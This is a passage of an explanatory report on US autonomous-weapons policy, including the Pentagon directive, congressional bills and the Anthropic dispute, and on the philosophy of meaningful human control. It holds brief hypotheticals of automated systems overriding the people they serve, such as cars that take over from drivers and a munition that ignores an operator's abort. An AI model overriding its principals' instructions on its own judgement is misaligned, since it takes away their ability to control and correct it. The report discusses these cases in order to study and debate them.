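In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had "been required to undergo" senior review. The outlet saw two possible explanations. Either no programme had the combination of features that triggers a review, or the programmes that did had received waivers. The Pentagon's wording fits the first explanation better, because a weapon needs a waiver only if it would otherwise require review. It would not be surprising if no programme had qualified, given how broad the exemptions are.

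Officials have disclosed less since then. When campaigners asked about the history of the process in January 2023, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on specific weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Public information does not show whether a senior review has ever taken place, or whether one has ever changed or stopped a weapon.

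According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's separate AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that use AI for target recognition. Both senior reviews require consistency with the department's AI principles, so reviewers ought to catch such lapses in any autonomous weapon that reaches them, but early-stage projects would not have reached them yet.

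### An order the Pentagon can rewrite

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 version of this internal order, and her successors can replace it without a vote in Congress. Superiors can discipline people who ignore it, and they can refuse to buy a weapon that has not passed review. But the order itself sets no penalties and gives outsiders no right to sue. If the munition killed people living beside a radar, their families could not sue the Pentagon for skipping senior review.

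The current leadership wants to move faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy which declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). On 5 June President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set Hegseth a deadline of 3 September and required him to review the text every year after that.

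The memorandum does not mention human judgement. It tells the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and respect the chain of command. It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". American diplomats have resisted the word "control" in Geneva, but the memorandum uses it in a weaker sense than campaigners do. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. A supervisor who could recall a swarm after its first bad strike would have that ability, even if nobody had judged the strike beforehand. The Pentagon could keep the judgement clause or weaken it without contradicting the president's orders.

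Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected mainly on military grounds. Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker testing could lead to autonomous weapons hitting American or allied troops. He added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians to get American forces expelled from the host country. He asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. Horowitz, who had left the government, told NOTUS he was less worried about a revision because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. The military does have an interest in reliability, but reliability does not guarantee human judgement.

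The September deadline passed, and no new version appears to have become public by early December 2026. The latest known text is still the 2023 one, with its judgement clause, senior review and exemptions. The Pentagon could have revised its policy without publishing it, since the law requires it to inform the defence committees of Congress but not the public.

A reorganisation may force changes anyway. Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027 and that planners want it to have powers like those of an armed service, including over purchasing. The directive assigns testing, training and legal review to the existing services, Special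 Operations Command and the defence agencies. The new command would not be on that list, but the requirement for senior review would still apply to any weapons it bought.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress can set rules that the Pentagon cannot rewrite, but so far it has mostly used the annual defence act to ask for information. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive, and to explain why. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

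In section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress requires the secretary to send the committees the reasons for a waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration within 30 days after issuing it. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. It can arrive after the weapon is in use, and the committees gain no power to revoke the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also need not send an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

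The section also covers waivers under "any successor directive", so replacing the directive would not automatically end the duty to report. But if the new directive abolished senior review, there would be no waivers to report under this section. Broader exemptions would also reduce reporting, because an exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver.

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed writing much of the directive into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would oblige the secretary to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons. This duty is stronger than the requirement in the directive's central sentence, which engineers satisfy by making judgement possible. If a commander launched the munition without looking at the intelligence, the secretary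 would have failed in this duty.

The bill does much less to explain "appropriate". It sets out two levels of human judgement but defines them by the risk a weapon poses to human life or safety if it fails. Level 1 applies to weapons that pose little or no risk, and Level 2 to those that pose a moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify what more a commander must do for a Level 2 weapon than for a Level 1 weapon.

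Its review process would be stricter about timing, with review starting before prototyping and approvals expiring after three years. But the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would carry out both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman before fielding, and the Under Secretary for Policy could no longer refuse approval. This would loosen the process, because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also sets priorities for developing autonomous weapons and so has more of a stake in the result than the Under Secretary for Policy.

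To exempt a weapon that nobody monitors continuously, the secretary would have to find, after a review, that it was safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. He would then notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Unlike section 1061, this process would give Congress a say before the weapon was exempt. The bill would also forbid autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

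The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this language into the fiscal 2027 defence bill it approved in June. According to Liang, the committee's text repeats the duty to ensure appropriate judgement and adds that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require a way for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The records could matter more than the new phrase because, if the munition dived on a weather radar, investigators with access could check which signal it had matched and whether its operators had seen the same mistake before.

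Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still use it. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and would give it a year to write a new policy with procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate bill had yet to reach the floor, and in July both texts were still drafts that negotiators could change substantially.

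### Limits in supplier contracts

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon can try to set their own limits, which can be stricter than the directive's. The main test has been the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the department later asked the companies to allow use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

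Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them. The directive would leave that decision to testers and senior officials, who could approve such a weapon even if Anthropic considered the AI unreliable. The dispute was over who makes that decision, although the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

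On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures it was reviewing.

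The later rulings also differed, because the government had used two different laws. In August the California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The courts ruled on free speech and supply-chain security, so a commander cannot learn from their rulings how much judgement is appropriate.

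Suppliers find it hard to enforce even the limits that the Pentagon accepts, because they may not know how the military uses their products. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited using Claude to incite violence or develop weapons, yet the military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using Claude helped start the dispute.

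Since June the government has also sought to remove the supplier's most direct remedy, which is to disable the system. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reads this as preventing a company from withdrawing a deployed model even when it has safety concerns. A contract could in theory still ban use in autonomous weapons, because such a ban does not itself disable the system. But Hegseth had already ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that wants a stricter limit than the directive's can still decline to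 sell.

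## The tracking condition and responsiveness to human moral reasons

The American standard lets officials decide the amount of human judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, instead asked what must connect a person to a machine's behaviour before it is fair to hold that person responsible for it, and derived two conditions from their answer. Under the tracking condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition, which the next section covers, requires a person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires an operator to approve each attack.

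### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for their actions if everything they do has causes outside their control. Compatibilists think they can, if they control their actions in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it allows that people can remain responsible when machines make decisions. If responsibility depended on a special human power to act independently of such causes, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility at once.

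Their starting point is a 1998 theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two parts:

- **Reason-responsiveness.** The process that produced the action can recognise strong reasons to act differently, and can act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances.
- **Ownership.** The process is the person's own. She understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them.

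A man with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street may know he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour lacks reason-responsiveness, because the phobia keeps him indoors even when he has strong reasons to go out. A brainwashed person lacks ownership, because her behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin still owns the result, because she knew the method was random when she chose it.

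Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to equipment, citing the view in cognitive science that human thought and action often depend on things outside the brain. When a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a radar, the process that ends in the explosion includes her planning, her staff's intelligence work and the seeker's software. Applied to this larger process, Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of reason-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, and their requirement of ownership becomes the tracing condition.

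### Nozick's test for knowledge

To make "responsive" more precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well founded without being knowledge. In their example, a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to the previous year's final between the same two men. She returns, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is this year's champion and turns off the television. Play resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and well founded, but she is right by luck.

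According to Nozick, a person knows something only if:

1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were not true, she would not believe it;
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

The viewer fails the third test because the old footage would have convinced her even if Federer had lost. The fourth test adds to the first two by covering slightly different circumstances in which the belief would still be true. If a trivial change would have made someone stop believing it, they did not really know it.

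Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies the test to a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a building she may lawfully attack. Her data feed shows civilians walking past. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. If she holds fire she will spare them, yet she does not know they are there, because the feed would have shown them even if the street had been empty. Another faked feed could hide civilians who are present.

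### Tracking facts and reasons together

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people behind it. To track the facts, it must register children at the target if and only if they are there. To track moral reasons, it must change its behaviour when those reasons change. If the apparent children turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reason for calling off the attack might disappear, and the system would have to adjust. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, calls these two requirements world-tracking and reason-tracking, and includes changes in people's instructions among the things a system must respond to.

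As originally worded, the tracking condition requires whatever makes the decisions to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. Responsiveness concerns what the system would do if things were different, so a good record of past strikes does not establish it. The condition is partly a moral one, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and people who accept the condition may still disagree about that.

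The "system" includes more than the weapon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain that a driving system includes drivers, cars, roads, traffic lights, and the laws and institutions behind them. For the radar munition, the equivalent system would include the operator, the commander, the intelligence staff, the lawyers and the rules of engagement.

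This broad definition answers the objection that no machine understands moral reasons well enough to respond to them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the machine does not have to understand them, because people in the system can do so, or engineers can build the right response into the design. Planners can also change the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. However, a defence ministry could also use the broad definition to claim that good procedures make up for a poor seeker. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" matter here because they require the ministry to show that the procedures change what the weapon does.

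### Right answers for the wrong reason

A machine can give correct answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so using the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow and the husky photographs did not, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if every missile launcher in a seeker's training pictures stood under camouflage netting, the seeker might learn to detect netting and later dive on a farmer's covered haystack.

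Even when a seeker has learned the right features, most of its flags can be wrong if lawful targets are rare. Suppose a seeker flags 98% of lawful targets and 2% of everything else. On a busy road with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets, it flags 98 vehicles correctly and 198 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags are mistakes. In a military column of 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are lawful targets, it flags 882 correctly and 2 wrongly.

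The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, *s* the share of lawful targets that the seeker flags and *f* the share of other vehicles that it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With this seeker, about 28% of the vehicles present would have to be lawful targets before 19 flags in 20 were correct.

The seeker passes Nozick's third test equally well in both places, since it ignores 98% of the civilian vehicles it meets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine can track facts imperfectly, and suggest setting a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose. But a threshold for the seeker alone would not distinguish the road from the column, because they differ in their traffic, as the areas did in the search for a frigate. If the commander sends the munition to the column and keeps it away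 from the road, the system as a whole may satisfy the tracking condition. If she doesn't know what is on the road, the system fails the condition even though the seeker works as the testers said.

The calculation also assumes that the seeker's error rates stay the same everywhere. Suppose that in snow it flags only 60% of lawful targets and wrongly flags 6% of other vehicles:

| Setting | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
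|---|---|---|---|
| Road, clear weather | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| Column, clear weather | 882 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Road, snow | 60 | 594 | 9% |
| Column, snow | 540 | 6 | 99% |

Snow mostly causes the seeker to miss targets in the column, but on the road it triples the number of civilian vehicles flagged. Snow has also had a large effect on a real system. Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to the news-sharing site Nordot, that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The Maven figures are for an early version of a decision-support system and do not include false alarms, so they do not show how many civilian vehicles it would have flagged. An enemy can make both problems worse by hiding among civilian traffic, which lowers the share of lawful targets, and by disguising military vehicles as civilian ones.

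Devitt concludes that a weapon which may act only when it knows must be highly competent in a specific setting, and so will be reliable only within narrow limits. Her example is the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode checks whether an object is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it and is travelling at a speed within set limits. She considers this safe because only weapons could meet the criteria, although a fast aircraft heading for the ship might come close to meeting them. Correct identification also does not settle whether to attack. A system that correctly identifies an ammunition lorry parked beside a clinic must also respond to the reason for not attacking it.

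### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be, so they could be those of the operator, the commander, the designers or the legislators. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale according to how closely each one influences what the system does. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, and because she wants to be rested for work. Her intention to steer is a near reason, her plans are more distant ones, and laws and social norms are more distant still. The scale depends on the order of the reasons, not the time that passes. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the intention is still a near reason even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

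Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which neither a Tesla on Autopilot nor its driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that more distant reason by itself. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control, and that better automation can sometimes increase it.

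As an illustration, they suggest that a car could follow two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

In one story, Lucy is driving home in fog when her car takes over and swerves around a wreck, because her plan to get home safely is a more distant reason than her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck and wants to keep going, but his car pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

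These rules would work badly in a weapon. They would make a munition refuse an operator's order to hit a hospital, because the law of war is more distant than the order. But they could also make it ignore her attempt to abort a lawful strike on a radar when a bus stops beside it, because the campaign plan is more distant than her sudden wish to spare the bus. A reason's distance from the action does not measure its moral importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other rules are possible and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. The scale helps a designer list the reasons that might conflict, but someone still has to decide which should prevail.

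Distant reasons are also easy to neglect when a system makes many small decisions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a system can track near reasons perfectly while failing to track distant ones. They imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she is committed to supervising. Similarly, a group of munitions might destroy several bridges, each a lawful target, and together cut a town off from its hospital. People approving each strike might not notice the pattern. Baum and colleagues want people to write down the distant reasons before the system acts, along with the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The system can hand a decision back only if it can still reach someone, which a munition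 with a jammed radio link cannot do.

### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

"Reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Similarly, suppose a commander orders a strike on a convoy because she believes it is carrying ammunition, when it is carrying refugees. A munition that carries out her intention tracks her motivating reason, while one that detects the refugees and breaks off the attack tracks the normative reason.

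Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug's effects and a belief that the drug will produce them. She still lacks control, because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from guidance control, it should also require responsiveness to normative reasons.

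This creates a difficulty for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the system satisfies both tracking and tracing, since the weapon responds to her aims and to the battlefield features she cares about, and she is plainly guilty. On their view, a system under meaningful human control can therefore serve a bad cause. But they reach this verdict by counting the commander's actual aims as the relevant reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the same weapon would fail the tracking condition, because the strong reasons against the attack make no difference to what it does.

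Each reading has a drawback. If people's actual aims count, a weapon that obeys a war criminal meets the condition. The condition then ensures only that someone is to blame and does little to prevent unlawful killing. If normative reasons count, the condition protects civilians more, but a weapon that disobeys its commander could be under better "human control" than one that obeys her. Veluwenkamp's reading fits the derivation from guidance control better. A government that adopted it would need to say where the normative reasons come from, and the law of war is the obvious source because states already accept it.

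Veluwenkamp's other objection is that tracking may not identify who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all reasons apply equally to everyone. If preventing a death is a reason for the commander, it is equally a reason for the engineer. A weapon that responds to that reason does not track one person's reasons more than another's, so an investigator cannot work out from its behaviour whom to hold responsible. He thinks defenders of the condition could reject those moral theories, return to motivating reasons (which always belong to somebody), or leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition. He prefers the last option.

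Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role makes certain reasons hers. The duty to keep unpublished research confidential applies to a group leader because she belongs to her institution, even if the duty ultimately rests on reasons that everybody shares. The argument suits armies, which assign duties by rank and post. Baum and colleagues accept that it works only where the system tracks the role-based reasons of an identifiable person. A role can also give a commander a duty she cannot carry out because she lacks the training or the information. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is therefore safer for weapons, and it makes the tracing condition more important.

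### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons, even once identified, often do not favour one course of action, contrary to what the discussion has assumed so far. He uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but the two are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. There is no common unit for comparing the two lives.

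Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Commanders have responded to mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions, and have had to weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski considers it absurd to give each factor a number and have a decision-support system calculate the best response, because the numbers would create a precision that the reasons do not have. Proportionality raises the same problem, since no unit measures both civilian harm and military advantage.

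He finds that existing proposals do not solve it. Tracking only normative reasons does not help, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice. Some researchers would restrict a machine to situations within explicit moral limits, but hard choices can arise within those limits too. He also argues that the scale of near and distant reasons would have to give each reason a value, and that those values may have no common unit. This last criticism is only partly fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need only to order the reasons by distance. But that order does not show which reason is weightier, so the problem remains.

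A defender of the tracking condition could answer that nothing has gone wrong in these cases, because when the reasons permit either of two actions, a system that takes one of them has not ignored any reason. That is a good answer for a choice between two empty radar sites, but it is less satisfactory when different people live beside each site. The families of those killed may ask why the munition hit their street instead of the other, and the fact that the reasons permitted either strike does not explain why.

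Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies without endorsing one, and they would have different effects in a weapon:

- **Make the standard more precise.** Someone picks one exact version of a vague rule in advance. A commander might forbid any strike within 300 metres of an occupied building. The weapon can follow the rule, but the figure is partly arbitrary and she has to answer for it.
- **Commit to an option.** The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. On her account this is something that rational, self-governing agents do, so a person would have to make the commitment.
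- **Decline to choose.** The machine makes no recommendation when the reasons do not settle the matter. A weapon would have to hand the decision to a person or break off the attack, and if such cases are common it may seldom fire.

### What follows for weapons

The tracking condition allows a weapon to attack without an operator's approval. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, among others, have insisted that a human must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because a person can control an outcome that is distant in time and space. A munition may meet the condition without further human action if a commander has confined it to an area where it will behave as she has good reason to want, and if it would stop when the relevant facts or orders changed.

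In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought critics of autonomous weapons were probably right about the robots of the time. They believed a robot that decided to attack without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control. It might distinguish civilians from soldiers but fail to recognise civilians who had taken up arms. Machines have improved a great deal since then, so judging a current weapon requires testing both the weapon and the people who use it.

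The condition is also stricter than a rule requiring human approval, since a system can fail it even when a human approves every attack. The person may lack the information or time to judge, or may control only a part of the process that matters little morally. Suppose an analyst must approve any attack on a vehicle that the seeker flags on the busy road. If she sees only the seeker's label and a blurred image, she may approve an attack on a milk lorry as readily as one on a missile launcher, and automation bias makes this more likely. Her approval then does not make the system track the facts, because she would have made the same decision if they had been different. For the system to satisfy the condition, she would need a view of the target that could change her mind and the power to stop the attack.

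Engineers can test some of this without examining a system's inner workings. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a method for checking whether the decisions of AI models that drive cars respond consistently to explicit human reasons. A weapons tester could do something similar by running the same scene with and without an ambulance, in snow and in sunshine, and under rules of engagement that allow or forbid the strike. The ambulance and the rules should change the decision, but the snow should not, unless it makes the target too uncertain to attack. To test the system as the tracking condition defines it, the trial would have to include the crew and the commander, and it would still cover only the reasons the testers had thought of.

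Showing a breach after a real strike would be harder, because the tracking condition depends on what the weapon would have done if the facts or the orders had been different. Investigators would need the software, the recorded sensor data and the orders to rerun the attack with the details changed. As with meaningful human control, the force that carried out the strike normally holds this evidence, and the tracking condition is a philosophical proposal that does not oblige the force to share it.

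## The tracing condition and the person who answers for the outcome

A munition could respond to every relevant reason and still kill someone by accident, and we could not tell from its behaviour who should answer for the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added the tracing condition so that somebody could answer for it.

### An earlier choice

Philosophers of responsibility use "tracing" to mean attributing responsibility for an outcome to someone because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be too impaired at that moment to control the car, and people do not normally blame someone who lacks control. They still blame the driver because he chose to drink while knowing that he would drive home. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

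Unlike the drunk driver case, which involves one man at two moments, an attack with an autonomous weapon involves many people and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea with the example of a collision-avoidance system that steers an aircraft away from others that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they may override it in some cases, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden his. A pilot with a faulty system may therefore have no real chance to prevent a collision once the emergency begins.

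Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that operators have a duty to check, before they start, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others inspect it for them. If the pilot could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer avoid. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he made a proper check and the system failed because one of them had neglected a duty, responsibility may trace back to that person.

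This duty creates another for designers, who must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult. Before launching the radar munition, the commander needs to find out whether its seeker can distinguish an air-defence radar from a weather radar, and what the munition does when it loses its radio link. A manufacturer that keeps the error rates secret prevents her from checking and takes on part of the responsibility. She still has some, because she can decide not to launch if she asks and gets no answer.

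### Two demands on the same person

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to meet two demands. She must understand, or be in a position to understand:

1. what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
2. that others may justifiably blame her, or react morally in some other way, because of those effects and her role in them.

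Being "in a position to understand" is enough, so a commander cannot escape responsibility by not reading the manual. But if the air force never trained her, she may not have been in that position.

The same person has to meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Together, the armed forces and their suppliers have the necessary knowledge and a clear assignment of responsibility, but no individual has both, so the tracing condition fails. The example also shows why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to do more than find a culprit afterwards, since a commander who knew what the programmers knew might have cancelled the attack.

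The condition requires only "at least one person", who can be far from the attack. Read literally, it might let a chief engineer who understands the munition, and expects blame if it goes wrong, be the responsible person for every launch, although she would know nothing about who lives on a particular coast. A stricter reading would exclude her, because the first demand requires understanding the effects of using the weapon, and those depend on the place. A government that adopted the condition could remove the doubt by specifying which post the person must hold, such as that of the officer who orders the attack.

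### Tracing and traceability

Military policies often call for AI to be "traceable", which is different from meeting the tracing condition. A traceable system is one whose data, design and decisions are documented and open to audit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists traceability beside explainability among its principles of responsible use, and some delegations in Geneva use the word in a similar sense. The "traceable" principle in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. That understanding resembles the first demand of the tracing condition. A separate principle makes personnel responsible for the AI they develop and use, but neither principle requires the person who understands a weapon to be the one who expects to answer for it.

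An attack can be fully traceable without meeting the tracing condition. Suppose a drone searching for missile launchers destroys a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. Its complete log records every image, the software version, the confidence score, the order to launch and the name of the officer who gave it. The engineers knew that the latest update sometimes confused pipes with launch tubes, but assumed that crews would watch for this. The officer had heard that the update fixed the problem. Investigators can reconstruct the attack second by second, but they will find nobody who both understood the weapon and expected to answer for what it did.

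In the second strike, an older munition without a data recorder hits a civilian radar. The commander had trained with the munition for months and knew that it could not tell a weather radar from a military one. She therefore chose an area where her intelligence showed no civilian radars, and told her staff that she would answer for any mistake. The strike satisfies the tracing condition because she understood the munition's limits and accepted responsibility for using it, even though the strike left almost no record. A log can't give a commander that understanding, but it can supply evidence of it. Without one, investigators would find it hard to prove what she knew if she later denied it.

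### How much understanding is enough

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes how the weapon compares with human-operated ones, whether it can comply with IHL where it would be used, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who reproduce the list, doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures tell them to.

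Kozlovski notes that the tracing condition does not settle whether a person must know how a system typically behaves or have expert knowledge of its inner logic. Its defenders left this open deliberately so that the condition could suit different systems. For a system that has learned from data, the choice decides whether anyone can meet the condition. If the condition requires knowing the inner logic, few weapons that rely on large neural networks would pass, since even their engineers can only partly explain them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts the philosopher Andreas Matthias's argument that people ordinarily trace a machine's error back to its designers or owners because they set its operating parameters, and that machines which learn from experience undermine this practice.

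Knowing typical behaviour is a more realistic standard, but an average can mislead. A commander who knows only that the seeker flags 98% of lawful targets might send it to the busy road, where two flags in three were wrong. She would also need to know where the testers measured the error rates, what is known to confuse the seeker and what the weapon does when a classification is uncertain. Trainers could test this knowledge by showing her recorded scenes and asking which vehicles the weapon would attack. They would have to repeat the test after a major software update, because the update could change the weapon's behaviour.

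Explanations from the software may help, especially with decision-support systems. Kozlovski discusses a manager, Herbert, who turns down a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and no access to its reasoning. He does not know that he is discriminating and could not explain the decision to the applicant. An officer who approves a target on the recommendation of similar software is in the same position. But Santoni de Sio has since written that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps. This seems right for weapons, because a crew with four seconds to decide gains little from an explanation, and a commander who has watched hundreds of trials may predict a seeker's mistakes without one.

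### Scapegoats and volunteers

Naming someone to answer for a weapon is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Kozlovski considers the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Responsibility might have fallen on the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed the car on the road or Uber itself. Arbitrarily picking the driver or an engineer would not satisfy the condition, because whoever is responsible needs training for the role and a practical way to act on it. A junior operator who signs for a swarm she can't call back lacks that practical means, so blaming her would make her a scapegoat.

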